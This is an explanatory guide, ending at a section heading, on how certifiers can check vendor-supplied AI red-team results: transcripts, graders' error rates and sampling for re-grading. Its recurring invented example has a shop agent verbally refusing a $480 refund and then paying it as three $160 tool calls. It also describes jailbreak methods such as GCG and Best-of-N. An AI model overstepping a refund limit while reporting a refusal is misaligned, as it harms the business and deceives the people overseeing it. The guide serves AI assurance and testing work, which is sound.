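# Checking AI safety tests run by someone else: how a certifier can verify red-team results

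## What does a certifier receive, and what does it have to establish?

In AI safety certification, an outside body (the certifier) compares an AI product with a published standard and signs a certificate if the product meets it. Much of the evidence comes from red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make an AI system misbehave to find its weaknesses. A customer-service agent (an AI system that can take actions as well as talk) might face thousands of attempts to get it to pay out money or reveal a stranger's address. Often the company that sells the product ran these tests itself or paid another firm to run them, so the certifier receives a large file of results and has to decide how much to trust them.

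The vendor is the company whose product is up for certification. The tester runs the tests and may be the vendor's own team, a hired firm or the certifier. An auditor inspects the vendor's policies, records and technical safeguards and writes a report. The certifier decides whether the product meets the standard and issues the result in its own name. The party relying on that result is usually a business that wants to buy the product or an insurer that has to price the risk. One organisation can hold several of these roles. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the startup behind a certification scheme for AI agents called AIUC-1, is both tester and certifier.

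Outside reviewers do similar work for the companies that build the most capable AI models. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association of these companies, uses the term "confirmatory assessment" for a review of how a developer ran its own tests and whether its conclusions follow. The reviewer may repeat some of the tests, examine the methods or review the whole assessment. In what the Forum calls a "robustness assessment", the reviewer uses its own methods instead.

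### One test, from prompt to summary table

For example, an online shop's AI agent might be allowed to refund up to $200 per customer, with a human's approval required for anything larger. The tester writes a test case in which a customer wants $480 back for a returned coat and insists that a supervisor has already agreed. The case also includes a pass condition: the agent must not exceed its refund limit without approval. A script or a second AI model then plays the customer.

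The transcript is a complete record of the test's inputs, the agent's replies and any actions it took. In this one, the agent apologises and explains that it cannot refund $480 without approval. After the customer complains, the agent calls its refund tool three times, for $160 each time.

A usable transcript has to include the tool calls, because anyone who read only the conversation would see a polite refusal. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system) in July 2026, has a longer list: retrieved documents, the parameters and results of each tool call, the permissions the agent used, human approvals, and the consequences of each action. AIUC advises against treating a model's written reasoning as authoritative, because that reasoning may not match the steps the model took.

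Next, a grader decides whether the system passed or failed, and that decision is the verdict. The grader can be a person or a fixed rule, such as a program that adds up the refunds in the log. When there are thousands of varied conversations, the grader is often another language model. For each transcript, a program sends the model the pass condition, the transcript, and perhaps a few example verdicts. The program asks for "pass" or "fail", usually with a short reason, and stores the answer.

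The model can use only what the program put in that prompt. If the program left out the tool calls, the coat test looks like a pass. Even with the tool calls included, it can look like a pass if the prompt describes the limit as "$200 per refund" and omits that the limit applies to the customer's total. The grader would then record a pass even though the system misbehaved, which is a missed failure. The opposite mistake, a failure recorded against acceptable behaviour, is a false alarm.

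Finally, the tester counts the verdicts. The test batch is the full set of test cases, transcripts and verdicts that the tester hands over as evidence. The table below summarises an invented batch for the shop's agent. Its size (5,835 tests in 14 risk categories) comes from a real certification, but the categories and failure counts are fictional.

| Risk category (invented batch) | Tests | Recorded failures | Pass rate |
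|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised refunds | 420 | 6 | 98.6% |
| Leaks of another customer's data | 415 | 3 | 99.3% |
| Prompt injection (instructions hidden in content the agent reads) | 610 | 31 | 94.9% |
| Hallucination (made-up answers) | 540 | 28 | 94.8% |
| Harmful advice | 400 | 10 | 97.5% |
| Nine other categories | 3,450 | 39 | 98.9% |
| Total | 5,835 | 117 | 98.0% |

Testers often report the same result as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that made the system misbehave according to the grader. If every test in this batch is an attack, the rate is 117 ÷ 5,835, or 2.0%. The coat test is not among the 117, because a successful attack is counted as a failure when the grader misses the misbehavior.

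The certifier also needs to know whether the attack success rate is a percentage of attempts or of attacks, because the figure alone doesn't show which. Suppose a tester tries 100 different attacks ten times each, and 20 of the attacks succeed exactly once. The success rate is 2% if the tester counts attempts (20 of 1,000) and 20% if it counts attacks (20 of 100).

### Who runs and who reviews the tests under AIUC-1

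AIUC launched its scheme in 2025, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* (2026). The scheme has six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society (misuse for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction). Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* counts 51 requirements and 130 controls, the specific measures a vendor takes to meet those requirements. Half of the controls are mandatory. A first certification usually takes four to eight weeks. The certificate lasts 12 months, with technical retests every quarter and a new audit every year. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

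ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and voice agents, reported 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories when it announced an insurance policy for its agents. The AIUC-1 certificate had made the policy possible. The company described the tests as "confirming their robustness for enterprise deployment", but the announcement contains no pass rate, no list of the categories and no explanation of what counted as one test. The number of tests varies a good deal between companies. UiPath, which sells automation software, reported more than 2,000 technical evaluations for its own certificate. The scheme is still gaining users. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported a new certificate for a finance platform in November. A month earlier, the accountants' body AICPA had joined AIUC in a certification offering of its own (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

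Limebear writes that the scheme produces pass rates for each risk category and that the certified company receives an audit report with a full breakdown. A buyer who wants more than the headline count therefore has to get the details from the vendor.

According to AIUC's consultation response, accredited outside auditors currently assess the vendor's controls, while AIUC runs the recurring technical tests and issues the certificate after reviewing the assessment materials. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by the first audit firm that AIUC authorised, also says that AIUC runs the tests, and adds that AIUC's team first helps the vendor find and close gaps. Sources disagree about who issues the certificate. Limebear, writing for ElevenLabs, an AIUC customer, says the auditor decides whether to issue it. But Sensiba, an accounting firm that performs these audits, explains in *AIUC-1 Certification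 Services* that its report goes to AIUC, which issues the certificate. AIUC and Sensiba are better placed to know.

The auditor mostly reviews the vendor. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's role as an "Operational Controls Audit" of governance, policies, processes and controls. Sensiba also mentions production code, configuration and logs. It includes the technical results in its audit package and evaluates the whole package against the standard, so the auditor at least handles evidence from tests it did not run. However, neither Sensiba nor Schellman mentions re-grading, or judging a transcript again independently of the first verdict. Going by these descriptions, AIUC itself reviews its verdicts more closely than any other organisation does, and it also sells the insurance that its certificates give access to.

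As worded, the July 2026 text of AIUC-1, which AIUC attached to its response, would accept tests by a competent and independent firm that the vendor hired. This is looser than AIUC's current practice. Five requirements call for outside tests at least every three months, covering harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, customer-defined risks, hallucinations and tool calls. Each requires the vendor to appoint "qualified third-party assessors" and keep records of their qualifications and independence. None names AIUC as the assessor.

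A sixth requirement is titled "Third-party testing of adversarial robustness", but its text requires only a testing programme with at least quarterly tests and does not mention appointing an outside tester. However, AIUC's response lists it among the external evaluations.

The vendor's own tests play a smaller role. Requirement C002 covers internal testing before deployment, with documented results and a named person's approval, but this does not replace the outside tests. For the two requirements in the society domain, the first item of evidence is the results of the underlying model developer's tests of its own model, for cyberattack capabilities in one case and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities in the other. The certifier therefore depends on tests it had no part in, and often the vendor had no part in them either. The requirements and controls contain no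 procedure for checking these results or a hired firm's report.

### Four claims behind "98% passed"

A buyer who reads that an agent passed 98% of 5,835 safety tests will probably conclude that it rarely misbehaves, even when someone is trying to make it. That conclusion depends on four separate claims:

1. The tests ran as described, on the product that the vendor sells.
2. The verdicts are right.
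3. The attacks were strong enough to find failures.
4. The tests cover the risks that matter.

Any one of them can be false while the other three are true, and evidence for one is rarely much use for establishing another. For example, a certifier could re-grade every transcript correctly and still not know whether the agent in the transcripts is the one being sold. The summary table is the same in each of the following variations on the shop's batch.

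Suppose first that the tester worked on a copy of the agent with no refund tool connected. The copy could promise a refund, and in six tests it did, but it could not pay one. The other 414 passes in that category are correct verdicts on well-designed attacks, but they provide almost no evidence about an agent that can move money. A less obvious version of this problem arises if the vendor switches to a new model the week after the tests. AIUC's response lists many changes that should prompt a reassessment, including a new model version, a rewritten system prompt (the vendor's standing instructions to the model), an added tool and wider permissions. AIUC also warns that assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether a particular deployment has appropriate controls. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor can choose what to submit for certification.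 He recommends that buyers ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered.

Now suppose that the tests ran on the right agent, but the grader made the coat-test mistake, or something like it, in one of every 20 passes. About 286 of the 5,718 recorded passes are then missed failures. If the 117 recorded failures are all genuine, the agent misbehaved in 403 tests, and the true pass rate is 93.1%. The true number of failures is more than three times the recorded number because even a small error rate produces many missed failures among so many passes. False alarms can hide this problem because they offset missed failures in the total. If all 117 recorded failures were false alarms, the agent's real failure count would be 286, and none of the transcripts marked "fail" would contain a real failure for the vendor to fix.

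Weak attacks can make a test result misleading even when the grading is perfect. If every simulated customer makes one blunt request for money and gives up at the first refusal, the agent will refuse nearly all of them. The 98% is then an accurate measure of how it handles people who give up easily, but not of how it handles a fraudster, who may keep going for twenty messages or hide an instruction inside an uploaded receipt. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry, notes that some evaluations represent a typical user while others represent specialists or malicious users, and recommends that evaluators state the context of use they tested.

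Sensiba describes the usual order of work, in which vendors fix the weaknesses found in testing before they receive the certificate. These fixes improve the product, but if the final count comes from rerunning the same attacks afterward, a high pass rate may show only that the vendor has patched against those particular attacks.

The last possibility is that the tests were sound but incomplete. The shop's agent can also change delivery addresses, which a thief could exploit to redirect other people's parcels, and none of the 14 categories covers this attack. An omission like this can start when the vendor and the auditor agree the scope. Limebear explains that the requirements a system has to meet depend on its capabilities, so a tool that nobody mentions at that stage may never be tested.

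The overall pass rate also depends on which tests the tester chose to include. If the tester added 2,000 easy tests and the agent passed them all, the overall rate would rise from 98.0% to 98.5% with no change to the agent. The pass rate in the prompt-injection row would still be 94.9%, and a buyer whose agent reads incoming email all day should care far more about that rate than about the total.

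## How often do graders get the verdict wrong?

Graders get most transcripts right because most contain a plain refusal, which is hard to misread. Most errors occur in the small share that remains, which also contains most of the real failures. An automated grader can therefore agree with human reviewers on about nine responses in ten and still miss a quarter of the failures. How often a grader errs, and whether it tends to miss failures or report false ones, depends on the kind of grader and the material it is grading.

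### What each kind of grader looks at

The simplest method is refusal-phrase matching, in which a program searches the response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and records a pass if it finds one. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a widely used list of 37 phrases, including "never" and "is not". The typical mistake is to flag a harmless answer because it contains none of the listed phrases. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked for fake news invents a silly headline about a Tesla that runs on pizza and adds that the story is untrue, but the program counts this as a successful attack.

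Phrase matching can also err in the vendor's favour, since a harmful answer that contains "is not" counts as a refusal. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a phrase matcher labelled fewer than 1% of responses unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. Such a matcher would also miss the coat refund, because the agent's reply contains "cannot" and the three payments appear only in the tool log.

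A trained safety classifier is a model trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. It usually works from a fixed list of harms, so it tends to miss anything outside the list. OpenAI's Moderation service, for example, has no category for misinformation, and a general list of harms has no category for a vendor's own rules, such as a $200 refund limit. Classifiers also tend to react to alarming words. Wan and colleagues found that the Moderation service, which scores the response without the request, flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

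A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that receives written instructions with each transcript. It is the most flexible automated grader because the tester can write a separate pass condition for every test, but the model may not follow that condition. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models, three of them specialised safety judges, safety policies that differed from the usual ones. The models mostly kept to the idea of harm they had learned in training. They made better use of facts, such as short explanations of recent slang, which improved their verdicts on requests that contained it. Most of these tests involved judging users' requests, but the results for responses were similar.

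Human reviewers can apply an unusual rule and notice things that nobody thought to put in a prompt. They typically make mistakes when they don't know enough about the subject. The annotator in Wan and colleagues' study could tell whether code would work, but not always whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. Reviewers also disagree about what counts as harmful. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), one person marked 161 of 1,050 exchanges as harmful, another marked 103, and the language-model judge marked 163.

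### Eight graders on the same responses

Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 research papers on red-teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left it to the grader they used. The choice of grader therefore often determines what a reported attack success rate measures.

To measure the effect, the researchers applied eight graders from those papers to the same responses. They attacked two Llama models on 520 harmful requests using GCG, a method that automatically searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 responses without seeing the graders' verdicts and found 48 real failures, or 4.6%. For a single model, failure rates based on the graders' verdicts ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The table combines the results for both models.

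| Grader | Recorded failures | Missed failures (of 48) | False alarms | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase matching | 68 | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 65 | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 58 | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, score from 1 to 5, no criteria | 48 | 16 | 16 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, safe or unsafe, no criteria | 50 | 10 | 12 | 0.76 |
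| GPT-4o, score from 0 to 10, with criteria | 65 | 7 | 24 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 47 | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |

The last column is Cohen's kappa (κ), which measures how far two graders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. κ matters here because failures are rare, so graders that pass nearly everything will usually agree by chance. Two graders who each flag about 5% of responses at random will agree about 90.3% of the time. OpenAI Moderation agreed with the human labels on 960 of the 1,040 responses, or 92.3%, so its κ is (0.923 − 0.903) ÷ (1 − 0.903), or about 0.21. It caught 13 of the 48 failures. A grader that passed every response would have agreed with the human labels 95.4% of the time, with a κ of 0.

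A correct total is also weak evidence that a grader's individual verdicts are right. The judge that scored from 1 to 5 recorded 48 failures, the same number as the human, but 16 of those were false alarms and it missed 16 real failures.

All eight graders passed 918 of the responses and all eight failed 10. They disagreed on the other 112, which contained 39 of the 48 real failures. These disagreements were enough to reverse a comparison between two models. The HarmBench classifier failed the older Llama model more often than the newer one (4.4% against 1.9%), while OpenAI Moderation failed it less often (3.5% against 7.7%). The human labels showed little difference between the two.

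Even with the scores fixed, the tester has to choose a cutoff for failure. When the researchers counted a score of 3 or more out of 5 as a failure, the failure rate was 4.6%. When they counted only the maximum score, as some earlier work does, it was 1.3%. For the judge that scored from 0 to 10, the rate changed little with the cutoff (5.6% to 6.2%), because nearly all its scores were at one end of the scale or the other. A certifier who receives verdicts based on scores needs both the scores and the cutoff.

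The human labels are one person's opinion. The annotator wrote the criterion after a pilot round and applied it alone, so another annotator might have found 40 failures or 60. Wan and colleagues therefore treat the labels as a reference point, not as the truth. The figures for individual graders are less certain than the finding that graders disagree.

### How many flagged responses are really harmful

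*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is a larger study that tested five attacks on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. The attacks ranged from asking directly to Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request. A grader called StrongREJECT scored every response, and people labelled only those it flagged as harmful.

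The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired annotators to label another 4,272, for a total of 6,642 (the paper also gives 6,442). Of these, 1,437 were labelled harmful and 5,205 harmless, so almost four in five were false alarms by StrongREJECT. The paper's text reports 78% harmful and 22% harmless, but the counts show that these percentages are swapped.

The researchers next tested four other graders: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. The main comparison used 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, and on average the graders did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy varied with the combination of attack and model. On responses to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the larger Gemma model. Smaller models' responses were generally slightly harder to grade.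 Accuracy also varied by topic and by individual request, and the graders averaged 70% on the 41 easiest requests.

These results would have been poor at any cutoff. The researchers calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that a grader scores a randomly chosen harmful response higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and JailJudge on Llama-3.1-8B got between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. Combining the graders did not help much because they made many of the same mistakes, and on some requests almost all of them were wrong.

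False alarms distort results most when an attack makes many attempts and one flagged response counts as success. An attacker who tries thousands of variations will eventually get a harmless response that the grader flags, even if the model never produces a harmful one. In one comparison of five attacks, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

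For a certifier, the important limitation is that nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT, the first filter, had passed. The study therefore measures false alarms far better than missed failures, which are the errors that make a vendor's results look better than they are. It can show that one of the four graders passed a harmful response that StrongREJECT had caught, but not how many harmful responses StrongREJECT itself missed. The filter also removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to grade, so "coin flip" describes the graders' performance on difficult responses, not on a whole batch like the shop's. Part of the disagreement may also come from the labelling rule, which counted partial compliance as harmful even if the information was wrong.

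### Rules against language models in a scanning tool

Testers who don't build their own grader often use the one that comes with their testing tool. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) examined Garak, a popular open-source tool that runs prepared attacks on a model and reports success rates. Fixed rules such as phrase matching make up 82% of Garak's built-in graders.

The researchers ran 25 categories of attack on three models and collected about 23,000 responses. They graded each response twice, once with Garak's default grader and once with Grok-4.1 as a language-model judge. The two graders disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories. They disagreed on more than half in six categories, and on 97% in one, "Misleading".

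Disagreement alone doesn't show which grader is right, so the researchers added a third, GPT-5.2, with more detailed instructions and no access to the earlier verdicts. If GPT-5.2's verdicts are taken as correct, the default graders were 72% accurate across the 22 unstable categories and Grok was 89% accurate. The gap varied widely by category. On requests for malware, the default grader was 21% accurate and Grok was 95% accurate, but in a category called "Leak Replay" the default grader did better, with 88% to Grok's 79%. Replacing every default grader gave slightly worse results than replacing 17 of them.

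These accuracies measure agreement with GPT-5.2, another language model, which may share some of Grok's mistakes. Only one researcher checked GPT-5.2's verdicts, labelling 200 responses and agreeing with it on 93% (κ = 0.85). That uncertainty is too small to explain the gap between 72% and 89%, but a gap of two or three points in a single category would mean little.

### Missed failures with recent models

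GPT-4o and the older classifiers are no longer the best graders available. The most useful recent evidence comes from FAR.AI, a safety research organisation that tests how easily people can get frontier models to help with weapons and cyberattacks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to score each response for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and counted an attack as successful only if all three scores were high enough. They compared these verdicts with human labels for 600 attempts. Reviewers then labelled every disagreement again without seeing the earlier verdicts.

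The grader agreed with the final labels on 89.0% of attempts and raised false alarms on only 2.3% of the harmless responses. But it missed 23.6% of the real failures, and 33% of those in biology. This pattern is likely under a rule that requires three high scores, because one low score is enough for a pass. Timm and colleagues point out that there may be more successful attacks than they counted. The rule is sensible for an organisation that publishes accusations against named companies, but a certifier has more reason to worry about missed failures than false alarms.

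The 23.6% miss rate is the share of real failures that were missed, but a certifier needs to know what share of the recorded passes are wrong. Timm and colleagues' figures imply about 58 missed failures among roughly 400 recorded passes, or one in seven. The share of wrong passes would be lower for a system that rarely misbehaves, since there would be fewer failures to miss.

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) contains the same confusion. Two safety experts checked an automated judge's verdicts on 270 responses and found that it missed 26 violations and raised 10 false alarms. The paper reports a miss rate of 9.6%, or "1 in 10 violations", but that is 26 divided by all 270 responses. Its other figures imply about 195 real violations, so the judge missed about 13% of them. Most of the violations it missed were subtle harms.

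Testers can also tune a grader the other way, to miss fewer failures. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of language-model graders that the benchmarking consortium MLCommons chose partly to keep missed failures low. The set passed 16.4% of the responses that human labelers judged violating and flagged 37.9% of those they judged acceptable. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested agents that keep a memory of earlier work. In that test, a Claude judge raised 112 false alarms on one set of responses and missed only two failures.

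Error rates from one set of responses may not hold for another, even within the same project. A grader that flags 37.9% of acceptable responses would report a failure rate of at least 37.9%, even for a perfectly safe system. The MLCommons benchmark reports an overall failure rate of only 18.65% under attack, so the error rates can't apply to the benchmark's own responses. The 859 responses used for the human comparison were probably harder to grade than the benchmark's typical response. A vendor's figure for its grader's accuracy has the same weakness if it comes from someone else's test set.

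Using a stronger model as the grader doesn't necessarily fix the hardest misses. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied Jev, a commercial classifier that returns a probability of harm. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses (11%) in a public test set, and two open classifiers had similar rates. One of them, Llama Guard 3, missed 15 of the same 30 responses, compared with about three expected if the two classifiers' errors were independent. In a separate set, Jev confidently passed ten responses that human reviewers had labelled harmful. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught one of the ten.

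The human labels behind this result are shaky, so it may be less damning than it looks for two of the strongest models of 2026. The two reviewers agreed with each other only weakly (κ = 0.21), and no confidently passed response was called harmful by both. The models may have missed nine real failures, or they may have passed responses that the reviewers disagreed about.

### Wrong verdicts and disputed standards

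Suppose two reviewers read the coat transcript from the online shop, and one passes it. That reviewer made a mistake, and anyone can show this by adding up the refunds in the tool log.

Suppose that in another test the agent refuses a refund and the customer asks what else to try. The agent explains how to dispute the payment with a bank. One reviewer calls this harmful advice because it invites false claims against the shop, while another calls it ordinary consumer information. Both have read the transcript correctly, but they disagree about the standard for harmful advice, and nothing else in the transcript will settle that.

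Only the first kind of disagreement has a correct answer to check against. In the second kind, an "error rate" measures how much two opinions differ, and better graders won't reduce it. The certifier has to decide what the standard requires and write it down. If the written rule allows agents to explain payment disputes, the reviewer who recorded a failure made an error that the certifier can count.

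Wan and colleagues found both kinds in their data. In one plain error, OpenAI Moderation flagged a refusal because it mentioned a bomb. In another case, a model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 flagged the story for violence, while the HarmBench classifier passed it. Whether the story counts as a failure depends on whether the standard forbids any compliance with such a request or only output that could plausibly cause harm.

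Some apparent grader errors come from a mismatch between the grader and the standard. Of the 35 failures that OpenAI Moderation missed, 23 were responses to requests for misinformation, which it has no category for. If the certifier's standard covers misinformation, the grader is unsuitable for those tests, however well it detects the categories it was built for.

MLCommons partly addresses this problem by splitting the decision into two steps. A reviewer first scores how far a response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and how much practical help it gives, each from 0 to 2. A separate document sets the rule for turning those scores into a verdict. In most categories, a 2 on either scale is a violation. MLCommons can therefore change the rule without anyone rereading the responses. The scores also reveal disagreements that the verdict alone would hide. In a trial with nine reviewers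 and 40 responses, Maple and colleagues measured agreement of 0.88 on the final verdict but only 0.54 and 0.63 on the two scores. A single person labelled the remaining responses, so agreement can't be measured for most of the set.

A written rule reduces disagreement but doesn't eliminate it. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, ten annotators judged each item with the relevant safety rule in front of them. On model responses, their individual judgments matched the dataset's labels, which a language model had produced, 72.6% of the time, and the majority's judgment matched 82.7% of the time. A certifier can ask reviewers to look again at disputed transcripts, as FAR.AI did, to learn why they disagree. A second look should settle the dispute if one reviewer overlooked a tool call, but if both have seen everything and still disagree, the rule needs clarifying.

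### Why testers still use automated graders

If a person needs five minutes per transcript, grading the shop's 5,835 tests takes 486 hours, or about twelve working weeks, and someone has to repeat the work whenever the vendor changes its model. By contrast, Erez and colleagues calculated that replacing all of Garak's default graders with Grok would add $5.25 to the cost of a scan, and that replacing only the few worst would add $0.15 and raise accuracy from 72% to 82%. Lee and colleagues spent $0.14 to rescore 4,324 responses with a new version of Jev.

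Automated graders also make it easier to apply one standard throughout. Two people who share a batch may disagree about what counts as harmful, like the reviewers who found 161 and 103 harmful exchanges in the same set. If the tester uses one model version and one prompt, every transcript at least goes through the same procedure, and the tester can repeat it after correcting a mistake in the prompt. But a mistake in the prompt affects every similar transcript.

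Under favourable conditions, language-model judges agree very closely with human reviewers. In *RedDarwin* (2026), two annotators agreed with a DeepSeek judge on 95% and 96% of 100 responses to harmful requests from standard collections. In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026), GPT-4 matched the majority of three annotators on 96 of 100 responses (κ = 0.92). But those three annotators hardly ever disagreed with each other, so the cases were clear-cut. About half the responses in both samples were harmful, so neither study shows how a judge performs when failures are as rare as they are in the shop's batch.

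Good instructions help as well. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark for AI that acts in the physical world, gave GPT-5 reference answers and set criteria for each item. GPT-5's κ with the agreed verdict of two experts was 0.87 on one set of tasks and 0.86 on the other. The judge in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* reached a κ of 0.86 with one annotator on 185 responses, which the researchers had kept short by capping their length.

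Many commercial tests are harder to grade. The coat conversation runs over several turns, the misbehaviour is in the tool log, and the rule it breaks is specific to one shop. A judge's high agreement on short answers to familiar harmful requests is therefore weak evidence of how it would grade this conversation.

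## How much re-grading is enough, and how does it correct the reported rate?

To re-grade a transcript properly, a reviewer must read the conversation, check the tool log against the pass condition and record a reason for the verdict. At ten minutes each, twice the earlier allowance for grading, the online shop's 5,835 transcripts would take one person about 970 hours. That is far longer than a first AIUC-1 certification usually takes, so a certifier will normally re-grade only a sample. A fairly small sample can show that wrong verdicts are uncommon, but using one to correct the reported failure rate is much harder, especially when failures are as rare as in this batch.

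### The clean-sample rule

Suppose the grader gets a share p of its verdicts wrong. A transcript drawn at random has a correct verdict with probability 1 − p, so n transcripts drawn at random all have correct verdicts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The certifier wants a clean sample to be unlikely if the error rate is really as high as p. Setting the probability at 5% and solving for n gives:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

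For p = 5%, this is −2.996 ÷ −0.0513, or 58.4, so the certifier needs 59 transcripts.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean checks needed | Hours at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 10 |
| 2% | 149 | 25 |
| 1% | 299 | 50 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 100 |

If the reviewer finds no wrong verdicts among 59, the certifier can say with 95% confidence that the grader's error rate is below 5%. Here, 95% confidence means that if the true error rate were 5% or more, the chance of finding no wrong verdicts in a sample of this size would be at most 1 in 20.

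One sample of 59 from the whole batch gives little information about any single category. The 400 harmful-advice tests would contribute only about four transcripts to it. If the grader were wrong about a third of those 400 tests and right about everything else, the sample would still contain no grading errors about one time in four. A certifier who wants the 5% assurance for each of the 14 categories needs to check 59 transcripts in each and find no errors, a total of 826 transcripts and about 138 hours of work.

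Even then, the 95% confidence applies to each category separately. If the grader had a 5% error rate in all 14, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one category's sample would show no errors by luck. To be 95% confident about all 14 at once, the certifier needs to check 110 transcripts per category and find no errors, which takes 257 hours for 1,540 transcripts.

The formula slightly overstates the number of checks needed for a small category because it assumes that each transcript goes back into the pile before the next draw. Reviewers don't put transcripts back, so each correct verdict they remove leaves a higher proportion of wrong ones among the rest. For example, 55 clean checks are enough for a category of 400 tests with 20 wrong verdicts, and 45 are enough for a category of 100 with five. The correction saves few checks unless the sample is a large part of the category.

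A bigger practical problem is that samples often contain wrong verdicts, even when the grader is accurate. A grader with a 1% error rate has a 45% chance of making at least one error in 59 transcripts, and across 14 categories of 59 transcripts each, the reviewer should expect about eight errors. After one error in a sample, the grader's true error rate may still be below 5%, but the certifier needs a larger sample to rule out a higher rate. It needs 93 transcripts if the sample contains one error, or 124 if it contains two. The certifier also has to choose the sample size beforehand. If it starts with 59 transcripts and extends the sample to 93 whenever it finds exactly one error, the chance of wrongly accepting a grader with a 5% error rate rises from 5% to about 7.5%.

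All of this assumes that the reviewer recognises every wrong verdict. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, allowed for missed errors when they calculated how many transcripts someone has to read to show that a benchmark is sound. They were looking for flaws such as leaked answers and broken tools, but the same calculation applies here. If a reviewer notices only a share s of the errors, p in the formula becomes s × p. To rule out a 5% flaw rate, they needed about 75 clean transcripts from human reviewers, who they assumed would notice 80% of flaws, and about 120 from an automated scanner that would notice half. With reviewers who notice 80%, the shop's 59 checks per category become 74, and the total time rises from 138 hours to 173.

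### Why the certifier must draw the sample

The formula works only for transcripts drawn at random. If the vendor chooses the 59, a clean result shows only that the vendor could find 59 correct verdicts, which is possible with almost any grader. The certifier should therefore obtain the complete list of tests, ensure that nobody can change it afterwards, and draw the random sample itself.

Financial auditors have the same problem with a client's invoices. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530 Audit Sampling* (2022), the Irish edition of an international standard, requires the auditor to give every item a chance of selection. If a document is missing and the auditor can't check the item another way, the auditor must count it as an error. A certifier needs the same rule for incomplete transcripts, because otherwise a vendor could improve its result by losing the worst ones.

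The rule should also cover tests without a verdict. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark of how language models handle human rights, one judge's safety filter often blocked it from grading a response, disproportionately when the response violated those rights. If a tester drops such tests, the failure rate falls even though the product is no safer.

Random sampling can't reveal tests that are missing from the list. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US audit regulator's sampling standard, makes the same point about accounts. An auditor who samples recorded purchases won't find the unrecorded ones, and has to start from a source that includes them, such as later payments. If the shop's tester ran 7,000 tests and handed over 5,835, re-grading every transcript in the batch would not reveal the other 1,165.

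Near-duplicate tests provide less evidence about the agent than their number suggests. Suppose the tester wrote the 420 refund tests as 42 scripts with ten wordings each. If the wording makes no difference to the agent's behaviour, there are really only 42 tests. If the agent fails none of them, they rule out a failure rate above 6.9% for this kind of attack, whereas 420 independent tests would rule out anything above 0.7%. The clean-sample rule still works for the batch, even if the grader makes the same mistake on all ten wordings of a script, because the chance of drawing no wrong verdicts depends only on how many the batch contains.

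*ScopeBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents respect the limits of an assignment, accounts for this by treating all runs of a task as one group when it calculates confidence intervals. The certifier can do the same with scripts if the tester labels each test with the script it came from.

That label is also useful when the reviewer finds a wrong verdict. IAASA's standard suggests that an auditor who notices that errors share a feature should find and check every item with that feature. If the grader passed the coat refund because its prompt gave the limit as "$200 per refund", the certifier can find every test that used the same prompt. The vendor may argue that the error was a one-off, but under the standard an auditor can accept that argument only in "extremely rare circumstances", and only after extra work to show that the rest of the population is unaffected.

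### Re-grading passes as well as failures

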